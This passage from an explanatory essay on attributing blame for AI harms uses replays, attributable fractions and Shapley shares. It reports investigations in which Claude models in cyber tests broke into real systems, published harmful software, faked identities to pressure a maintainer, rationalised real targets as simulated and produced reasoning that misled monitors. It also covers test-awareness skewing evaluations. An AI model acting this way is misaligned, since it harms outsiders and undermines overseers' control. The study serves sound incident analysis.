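The difficulty is less severe for some other harms from chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her anti-seizure medication. An investigator could use medical research to help estimate how much reducing the medication raised the risk of death. The investigator would then need to determine whether she would have reduced it in the same way without the chatbot's schedule, which her conversations might show.

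### Where the climate analogy holds and fails

The climate scientists' calculation carries over fairly well to AI systems that do the same task very often and leave a record each time, such as those handling dose orders, taxi trips or loan applications. It is harder to apply to most incident data, because incident databases contain only incidents, whereas weather stations record mild days as well as extreme ones. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database included police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women, a medical transcription tool that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record, and a knife attack that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT's help. The role of AI differed so much between these events that a total would mean little. Calculating rates from such reports would also require knowing how often people used each system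 without incident.

Even for self-driving cars, US companies must report crashes but not miles driven, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Only Waymo volunteers the figures needed to calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise reports that the field has no common standard for safety claims. Jang's comparison of striking and struck vehicles is one way to compensate for the missing mileage. It uses crashes in which someone else hit the automated car as a rough measure of how much the car drives.

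Another weakness of the reports is that the operators write them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model reached that conclusion from the operator's account in only 7.

AI systems also change more quickly than the climate does. Waymo mostly pools data from all its software releases, because splitting it would leave too few miles for each. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole but less helpful after a crash in which one particular release was driving. Tian and Pearl likewise warn that their bounds can be used to predict the effect of a new policy only if the system stays constant. If the hospital's tool receives an update every month, most of the 100,000 orders used to estimate p1 may come from versions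 that no longer exist.

Unlike climate scientists, who can't assign greenhouse gases to some summers and not others, investigators of AI can run randomized experiments. A hospital can randomly assign its dosing tool to wards or orders, so that doctors' choices about when to use it don't bias the comparison. But overdoses are rare. At rates of 3 and 12 per 100,000 orders, even a trial with a few hundred thousand orders would give only a rough estimate, and the hospital would have to stop the trial if the tool began to look dangerous.

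## Re-running the AI system with one factor changed

An investigator with good records can run the original order through the dosing tool several hundred times in an afternoon and count how often it makes the same mistake, so she doesn't have to wait for a rare error to happen again. She can then change one thing about the order and count again. Nobody can rerun a heatwave this way, or retest the pharmacist, who now remembers the outcome.

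### How a replay works

A replay means re-running an AI system from a recorded point, with or without one factor changed. What a model does at a given moment depends on the model itself, its settings and the text it has received. Ordinary use doesn't normally alter the model, so loading the same version and feeding it the same text puts it back where it was. Most models choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same point can differ. The share of runs that go wrong therefore estimates how likely the harm was at that moment. (The exact replay in *AUDITA*, by contrast, reproduces the one run on record.)

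The investigator

1. chooses a point shortly before the harmful act;
2. changes one factor in the record, such as an instruction or a piece of evidence, and prepares a second version with a neutral edit in case any change at all affects the behaviour;
3. runs each version many times, with simulated responses from outside systems so that no run can do real harm;
4. grades every run by a rule she wrote beforehand;
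5. compares the rates, taking account of their uncertainty.

Suppose an investigator suspects that a missing unit in the hospital's order led the AI tool to propose a tenfold dose. She replays the original order 100 times and gets a tenfold dose in 40 runs. With the unit filled in, she gets 2 in 100. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 48, so the missing unit very probably contributed to the wrong proposal. With only ten runs of each version, she might have got 4 and 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 60 runs of the original order also show that the tool could quite easily have got it right.

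In climate scientists' terms, this is a storyline study that also yields a probability. It also meets the exogeneity condition, because the investigator sets the factor herself. But the replays cover only the tool's step, so they can't show whether the pharmacist would have caught a different wrong dose.

### Four incidents in misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and gave it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software where outsiders could install it, and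 then got into a real company's database.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and called them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September it had replayed key moments from those three and revised its view. It now also found misalignment, meaning the models had not behaved as their developer intended. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet.

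These findings are compatible because the misconfiguration and the model's behaviour can both be but-for causes. A reckless model could not have reached anyone without the open connection, and the open connection would probably have done no harm if the model had stopped at the first good evidence that the system was real. The two causes would sit under an AND gate on a fault tree, like the tool's proposal and the silent alarm in the hospital.

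The claim that a different model would have avoided this incident needs an experiment, while the claim about isolation hardly does. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan and had Mythos 5 and other models take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. These results support the claim about the model, although one turn is a very small part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. In the same test on an incident involving an unreleased research model, however, Opus 5 almost never held back.

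### What stopped the models

None of the instructions specified which systems the models could touch, so Anthropic replayed moments near Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped in 90% of replays. When one, two, or three turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, 45%, and 40% of replays, respectively.

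In these figures, the probability that the model carried on was 1 without a reminder and 0.10 with one. Tian and Pearl's lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity are therefore both (1 − 0.10)/1 = 0.90. The two bounds usually differ, but they meet here because the model always carried on without a reminder, so a reminder couldn't make it more likely to carry on. Sampling error aside, there is a 90% probability that the model carried on at that point only because it had no such reminder.

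For a reminder three turns earlier, the same calculation gives 0.40. Test designers would normally put such a rule at the start, perhaps hundreds of turns before the harmful act. The rule's effect might have faded by then, or it might have kept the model from going wrong in the first place. These replays can't show which, because they all begin after the model had gone wrong.

The table shows how often the models carried on in this and other replays.

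| Model | Change to the record | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of scope, immediately before | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
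| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when it was told outright that it had reached the live public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

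Opus 4.7 had recognised early on that its target was a real company, but it treated the company as part of the exercise. More proof that the company was real therefore didn't change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access did. In nearly all of the 23% of runs where it continued despite the notice, it only read information.

The research model's original target had shut down partway through the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from that moment and gave the model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns in every run. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The fourth incident suggests that having no way to quit also matters outside replays. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abort, but a second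 misconfiguration blocked the command. During that run, it tried to abort seven more times and also broke into a third party's system.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who read only the transcript might wrongly conclude that the model reliably stops at that point. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a two in three chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions are closely related, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate.

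The same experiment shows why neutral edits are useful. Adding a neutral sentence to the model's reasoning raised how often the model stopped from 5.5% to 14%. Adding a sentence stating that the environment was real raised it to 100%, but only part of that increase can come from the sentence's content.

### How much the choice of model mattered

A replay from the middle of a run can't show how often a model would have got into that situation in the first place. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulated tests that had no solution within the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Rounding these to 80% for the older model and 30% for the newer ones gives

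attributable fraction = 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.63.

In this simulation, about 63% of the harmful runs with Mythos 5 were in excess of what a newer model would have produced on the same impossible task. If the baseline were instead no AI system, or an isolated network, p0 for harm to real outsiders would be 0 and the fraction would be 1. Claude Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%, so using them as the baseline would give fractions of 0.52 and 0.85, respectively.

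The 0.63 also doesn't measure Mythos 5's share of the harm in the real incidents. Another AI model ran the simulated tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates. The fraction would stay the same if they all rose in the same proportion, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Anthropic's models had reached the internet by accident. In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities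 to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but the number of actions is a poor basis for comparing models because one run can produce many of them. Runs are a better unit. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and 10 runs included unsanctioned actions. One of the 10 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same nine out of 43. The denominators therefore match:

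| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| The other six models | 79 | 1 | 1.3% |

If the ten runs had been spread at random over all 122, the chance of nine or more involving Mythos 5 would have been about 3 in 10,000. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages for other agents attempting the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one bad run may have helped to cause others.

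The models may also have faced different conditions. AISI used two test networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The report doesn't break down the networks or the faulty prompts by model. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of the faulty prompts, they would explain some of the gap. They can't explain all the misconduct, since AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

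Like Anthropic, AISI found several contributing causes. It had not updated its judgment about internet access as models became more capable, had no live monitoring designed for these tests, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In October, AISI (2026) described the models' alignment failures as an additional dimension of the incident, alongside the security of its tests.

### Two investigations in October

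AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's replays of the most serious run, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. AISI edited this summary to add up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

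When asked directly, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope if it had been given about four clarifications. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack in every replay. The investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, and it carried on in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). This is close to the 10% in Anthropic's replays with a last-minute reminder. The two experiments concern different incidents and put the instruction in different places, but in both, a prohibition stopped the model far more often than facts about who would be harmed did.

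The original summary misleadingly called real people "personas". The investigators replaced such wording with neutral terms in every version, including the one with no clarifications. Mythos 5 continued anyway, so it apparently didn't need the misleading terms to continue from that point. They might still have mattered earlier in the run.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. With Opus 5 as the baseline, the attributable fraction would be 0.98, above the 0.63 from Anthropic's simulation. The scenarios differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition of harm. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic counted any of several severe acts, including creating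 a fake identity.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being tested in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment.

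The best evidence for the training explanation comes from Anthropic's September assessment. The company had left some exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training because employees found the version without them much more usable. It now calls this a mistake. To test the effect, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and retrained it with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the retrained version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

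This is a cleaner comparison than swapping Mythos 5 for Opus 5, because those two models also differ in other ways, including their ability to recognise tests. But Anthropic scored the retrained version in simulated tests as well. If the extra exercises made the model better at recognising tests, its score would improve for that reason too. So the experiment makes the training explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out AISI's.

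### A model's stated reasons as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators look there for a motive. Anthropic did this in July, and it now thinks its claims about what the models believed, based on what they had written, were too strong. In a later experiment, it showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

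Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. The researchers interpret this one-sidedness as motivated reasoning that favours finishing the task.

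A model's statements can accompany its conduct without causing it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, every harmful run included a claim that the systems or the people were fake. Evidence that changed Mythos 5's statements hardly changed its actions, but inserting a single sentence about reality stopped the research model every time. An investigator therefore has to test the role of a stated belief separately for each model.

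Stated reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the actions and their results. Investigators could therefore grade the actions before reading the explanations.

Some apparent reasoning comes from a model other than the one under investigation. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue, which AISI took as support for the view that the reasoning was deceptive. In the October replays, however, such refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, so a single refusal is weak evidence about a particular run.

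The reasoning is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding the incident at all, and they used it to identify many of the factors they later tested.

### Sources of error in replays

A replay that begins partway through a run keeps the model's earlier actions in the record it reads. If many of those actions were harmful, the model may continue them partly because they are in the record, as the fading effect of the scope reminder suggests. The replay therefore measures the effect of a change at that point, given everything before it. Replacing the model adds another problem, because the new model has to continue from actions it might never have taken.

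Full simulations avoid this, but a model may notice that its surroundings are artificial. In 89% of runs in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' results were fabricated. The investigators left that model out of their main analysis of the incident replays for a similar reason. Such beliefs can bias results in either direction, because a model may behave worse than in ordinary use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

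Both organisations relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. In AISI's simulations, Opus 5 ran the simulations, graded them and was one of the models being tested. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a consistent error affects both conditions. But even a consistent error can change the attributable fraction. If a grader wrongly flagged 10% of harmless runs, true rates of 80% and 30% would be measured as 82% and 37%, and the fraction would fall from 0.63 to 0.55.

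Test length can also distort the rates. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 used up its text limit on long reasoning before the simulation was due to end. Its 8% rate of trying to deliver harmful code might have been higher in longer runs.

Replays also require access that most investigators don't have. Anthropic could examine its models' internal workings and retrain one of them, while AISI couldn't test its hypotheses about training because it lacked the relevant information. A hospital that uses a dosing tool over the internet depends even more on the developer, who can change the model, its standing instructions or the software around it without changing the product's name. If the version that proposed the overdose no longer exists, the hospital can replay the order only on a successor. A correct dose from the successor wouldn't show that the original had been likely to get the order right.

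## Dividing one harm among several causes

Replays and overdose rates measure the effect of changing one factor at a time, but courts and insurers often want to divide the whole harm among its causes. Some harms are fairly easy to divide because different causes produced different injuries, but the others can only be divided by applying a rule.

### Harms that come in parts

Tort lawyers call a harm divisible if the evidence gives a reasonable basis for tracing separate parts of it to separate causes. If one driver breaks a cyclist's arm and another breaks her leg an hour later, the harm is easy to divide because each driver caused a separate injury. If both hit her at once and she dies, the death is indivisible.

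A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was somewhere in between. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet. This account comes from a later agreement between Cruise and federal prosecutors, as summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

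Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends its braking and steering commands |
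| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The injuries came in three stages: the Nissan's impact, the taxi's impact and the dragging. The taxi did not contribute to the first. According to the investigation reports Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the police found the Nissan driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal.

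Whether the taxi's software made a difference to the second stage depends on what the taxi is compared with. The taxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, but no human could have reacted that fast. Exponent, the engineering firm that did the technical investigation, estimated that a typical driver takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact would have had about two seconds to start braking, which might just have been enough. Koopman criticizes Exponent for repeatedly changing its standard of comparison, sometimes judging the taxi as a highly capable robot and sometimes as a reasonable human driver.

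The choice of baseline hardly matters for the dragging. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the taxi did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

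Dividing the harm into stages limits how much of it can be attributed to the taxi, but it doesn't limit the Nissan driver's part in the same way. Without the first impact, the other two would not have happened, so the Nissan driver is a but-for cause of all three stages. One of the commissioned reports emphasized this. Koopman calls the point "narrowly true" but says that it doesn't excuse the taxi from responding sensibly to somebody else's mistake.

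Dividing the harm also requires matching each injury to a stage of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. In a crash like this, scraped skin could clearly be attributed to the dragging, but a fracture might have come from any of the three stages, and a long hospital stay might have resulted from all of them together. Any harm that the medical evidence can't divide among the stages is still indivisible.

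Cruise's early accounts would have made even this division impossible, because they left out the dragging, the part of the harm to which the taxi most clearly contributed. The company showed journalists a video without it and omitted it from its first reports to the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Why removal effects add up to more than the whole

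The hospital overdose can't be separated into stages because the patient received one wrong dose. Dividing the harm by removing each factor in turn and measuring how far the risk falls gives shares that add up to 142%. Removing the tool prevents 75% of the 12 overdoses per 100,000 orders on short-staffed nights, and restoring normal staffing prevents 67%.

The rates show where the extra comes from:

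- With neither factor there are 2 overdoses, the background risk.
- The tool alone adds 2.
- Short staffing alone adds 1.
- The remaining 7 appear only when the tool and short staffing occur together.

Removing either factor prevents those 7, so both removal effects include them. The removal effect is 2 + 7 = 9 for the tool and 1 + 7 = 8 for staffing. Together they add up to 17, which is more than the total of 12.

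The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. An analyst introduces the factors one at a time, notes how much each one adds, and repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley share is its average addition. With two factors there are only two orders:

| Order | Tool adds | Short staffing adds |
|---|---|---|
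| Tool first | 4 − 2 = 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Short staffing first | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The tool therefore gets 5.5 of the 12 overdoses (46%), short staffing gets 4.5 (37.5%), and the background risk still accounts for 2 (17%). Apart from rounding, the shares now add up to 100%.

They do so because the Shapley rule splits the 7 joint overdoses equally, 3.5 to each factor. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable factors must get equal shares, and a factor that never adds anything must get nothing. But other rules are defensible. One could divide the 7 in proportion to what each factor does alone, 2 to 1, which would raise the tool's share to 56%. One could also assign all 7 to whichever factor came later. If the hospital had been short of pharmacists for years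 before it bought the tool, the tool's share would then be 9 of the 12, or 75%. If the tool came first, its share would be 2 of the 12, or 17%.

More data would make the four rates more precise, but it wouldn't show how to divide the joint overdoses between the causes. The split therefore depends partly on measurement and partly on convention. An investigator can say with some confidence that the tool's share is between 17% and 75% under any rule that gives it at least the harm it adds alone and at most the harm its removal would prevent. Any single figure within that range depends on the rule. The choice of rule also determines how to divide the extra ten points of peak flow in the Houston flood study, which the Shapley rule would split equally between climate change and urban growth.

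The Shapley shares also depend on which causes the analyst lists, so the rule has the same problem as counting boxes on a causal map. The alarm gets no share in the calculation above because it was off throughout. For the single overdose, an analyst could instead list the tool's proposal, the pharmacist's approval and the alarm's silence. All three were necessary, so whichever comes last in an order completes the harm, and each gets a third. If the analyst then splits the alarm's silence into two necessary failures, a faulty update and a missing test, each of the four causes gets a quarter, and the alarm's combined share rises from a third to a half.

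### NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition

Before dividing a harm among its causes, one must identify them, and the but-for test leaves out causes that were each enough to produce the harm on their own. The legal scholar Richard Wright set out an alternative, the NESS test, in 1985. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm.

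The test works well in the case of the bank that needed two rejections from its scoring models and got three. Any two of the rejections were sufficient, and each was necessary within its pair, so all three are NESS causes.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause does similar work and is precise enough for a computer to apply. The analyst first writes down the relevant events and how each depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, she then

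1. picks a set of events that really happened;
2. chooses, if she likes, some other events to hold fixed exactly as they were;
3. undoes the events in her set and works out whether the harm still happens.

If the harm disappears, and no smaller part of the set would have been enough, the set is an actual cause.

The definition works for pre-emption because it lets the analyst hold events fixed. In the case of the AI agent that deleted a company's database an hour before a faulty script would have, undoing the agent's deletion alone doesn't save the data, because the script would then have deleted it. But the script in fact deleted nothing. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and undoes the agent's deletion, the database survives, so the agent's deletion is an actual cause.

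Overdetermination doesn't require this step. When a CV-screening system and a recruiter both reject an applicant, only undoing both rejections would save the application. The pair is the actual cause, and each rejection is part of it. *AUDITA* proves that the two tests pick out the same factors whenever adding a harmful act can never prevent the harm.

### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give yes-or-no answers. Hana Chockler and Halpern added a score in 2004. The analyst counts the fewest other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. If that number is *k*,

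degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" uses an election as an example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

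In the hospital case, the tool's proposal, the approval and the silent alarm were all decisive, so each scores 1. Suppose instead that the hospital had two faulty tools that both proposed the tenfold dose, and either proposal alone would have put the order in front of the pharmacist. Neither tool would then be a but-for cause. Each would become decisive after one change, the removal of the other tool's proposal, so each scores 1/2.

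| Case | Factor | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Tool's proposal | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| One tool | Pharmacist's approval | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| One tool | Silent alarm | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two tools | Each tool's proposal | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Two tools | Pharmacist's approval | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
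| Two tools | Silent alarm | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |

The degrees are not shares of the harm, because they add up to 3 in both hospital cases, 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide. An analyst could divide each degree by the total so that they sum to 100%, but that would be another convention, and Chockler and Halpern's theory doesn't supply a reason for it. The degrees also don't take probability into account. A tool that errs once in a million orders gets the same degree as one that errs every day if both erred this time.

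In the Shapley column, the share assigned to faulty tools falls from 1/3 for one tool to a combined 1/6 for two, though neither tool is any safer. If a court used these shares to divide compensation, the two developers together would pay half of what one would have paid alone. That seems hard to justify to the patient or the pharmacist.

### Finding the culprit in a team of AI agents

Companies increasingly assign tasks to teams of AI agents. One agent might plan, another search the web and a third check the result. When a team fails, a developer may have to read a very long transcript to find out why, so researchers have tried to automate this work. Their standard test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 transcripts of failed tasks. For each one, a method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction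 would have made the task succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a table at step 12. Another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and at step 19 the team answers five instead of six. The decisive step is 16, although the failure becomes visible only at step 19.

The best methods in 2025, which had a language model read and judge the transcript, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used information from which others, then traces how errors spread through the map. With three different language models, it found the right agent in 68.5–72.3% of cases and the exact step in 48.9–52.7%. Better models don't explain all of this progress, because the same three models found the exact step in only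 15–18% of cases when they read the whole transcript at once.

Naming the right agent is easier than choosing the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Deng and colleagues did much better on part of a newer test, Who&When Pro, identifying the exact step 76–80% of the time. Each failure in that test comes from a single error planted in a run, so there is one definite cause to find. The cause may be less clear in the older transcripts. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that several steps in a transcript can each meet the definition of decisive, and that the older benchmark counts only the earliest as correct. Their method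 improves on earlier results for the exact step by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two halves. When several corrections would each have saved the task, it chooses between them using preset rules about responsibility, such as how to separate the planner from the agent that carried out the plan.

The decisive step is therefore a but-for cause selected by a tie-breaking rule. Under that rule, the tool's proposal would be the correct answer for the hospital overdose, and naming the pharmacist or the alarm would score zero. The rule is reasonable for showing a developer where to start, but it is poorly suited to dividing harm among several causes.

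Most of these methods also never test their answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to support causal claims with replays.

### Audita

*AUDITA* describes a five-part system of the same name that re-runs the incident and can assign responsibility to several agents at once. The system is the most complete attempt so far to turn the theory of actual causes into a working audit.

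Each agent signs its messages with a private digital key. Each message also lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it should have. The system gives each batch of messages a shared fingerprint, so a forged message fails verification and a deleted one leaves a visible gap.

After someone defines the harm, Audita traces back through the messages that led to it and drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the script that ran after the database was already gone. Audita's formula then divides 1 by the total number of events in the cause and events the analyst holds fixed. Dropping the script therefore raises the agent's score from 1/2 to 1 for a deletion it carried out alone.

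The system searches the remaining messages for actual causes and grades each participant by the highest degree it reaches through any of them. An agent therefore can't lower its score by spreading one harmful command over ten messages. A failure to act also counts if the participant had a registered duty to act, so the hospital's silent alarm could appear as a cause.

The system then undoes each proposed cause and re-runs the incident. It reports a cause only if undoing it lowers the risk of harm by at least a preset amount.

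**Duty.** Whether a participant broke a rule is a separate finding from whether they caused harm. A participant can break a rule without affecting the outcome, or cause harm while following every rule. Under the system, a participant is culpable only if there are findings of both breach and causation.

In the main test, a team of language models solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. The researchers planted faults and compared each method's scores with the correct ones, so an error of 0 means a perfect match. They also built a set of simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents.

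| Method | Error, mathematics team | Average error, factory incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole transcript | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Undoing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without the duty check | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159–0.170 | 0.000 |

The lower figure for the mathematics team, 0.159, comes from a version that is not given the correct answers to the problems, which is how the system would have to work in practice.

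These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers defined the correct scores using the same theory of responsibility and duty that Audita applies. The table therefore partly measures whether the other methods share Audita's definitions. Shapley shares measure something different and were bound to do badly on some of the incidents. Even so, they beat Audita with the smallest language model in the mathematics test, by 0.041 to 0.111. On the Who&When transcripts, which nobody can re-run, a cut-down version named the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41–51% for language models reading the same transcripts.

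A fairer comparison uses 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. This result doesn't depend on how one scores shared responsibility, and is a good reason not to let a language model investigate an accident by reading the log.

### How often failures have more than one cause

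According to *AUDITA*, 95–98% of the mathematics team's failures were caused jointly by a solver and the aggregator, but its counts for three batches (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give a range of 91–98%. By either figure, a method that identifies only one cause would have missed another in nearly every failure.

There is little reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere, because the researchers planted the faults and gave the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most of the bad outcomes if carried out. A team without such an agent would have fewer joint failures by definition. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in tests of attacks on AI agents. About 85% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services, but about 85% of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially weak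 at handling those responses.

Who&When, whose failures do not come from Audita's own team, offers some support. In 58.7% of its transcripts, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work stayed silent during the decisive error, and the benchmark attributes the failure to another agent. Nobody can re-run those transcripts, so it is unknown whether speaking up would have saved the task.

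### What Audita assumes

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions.

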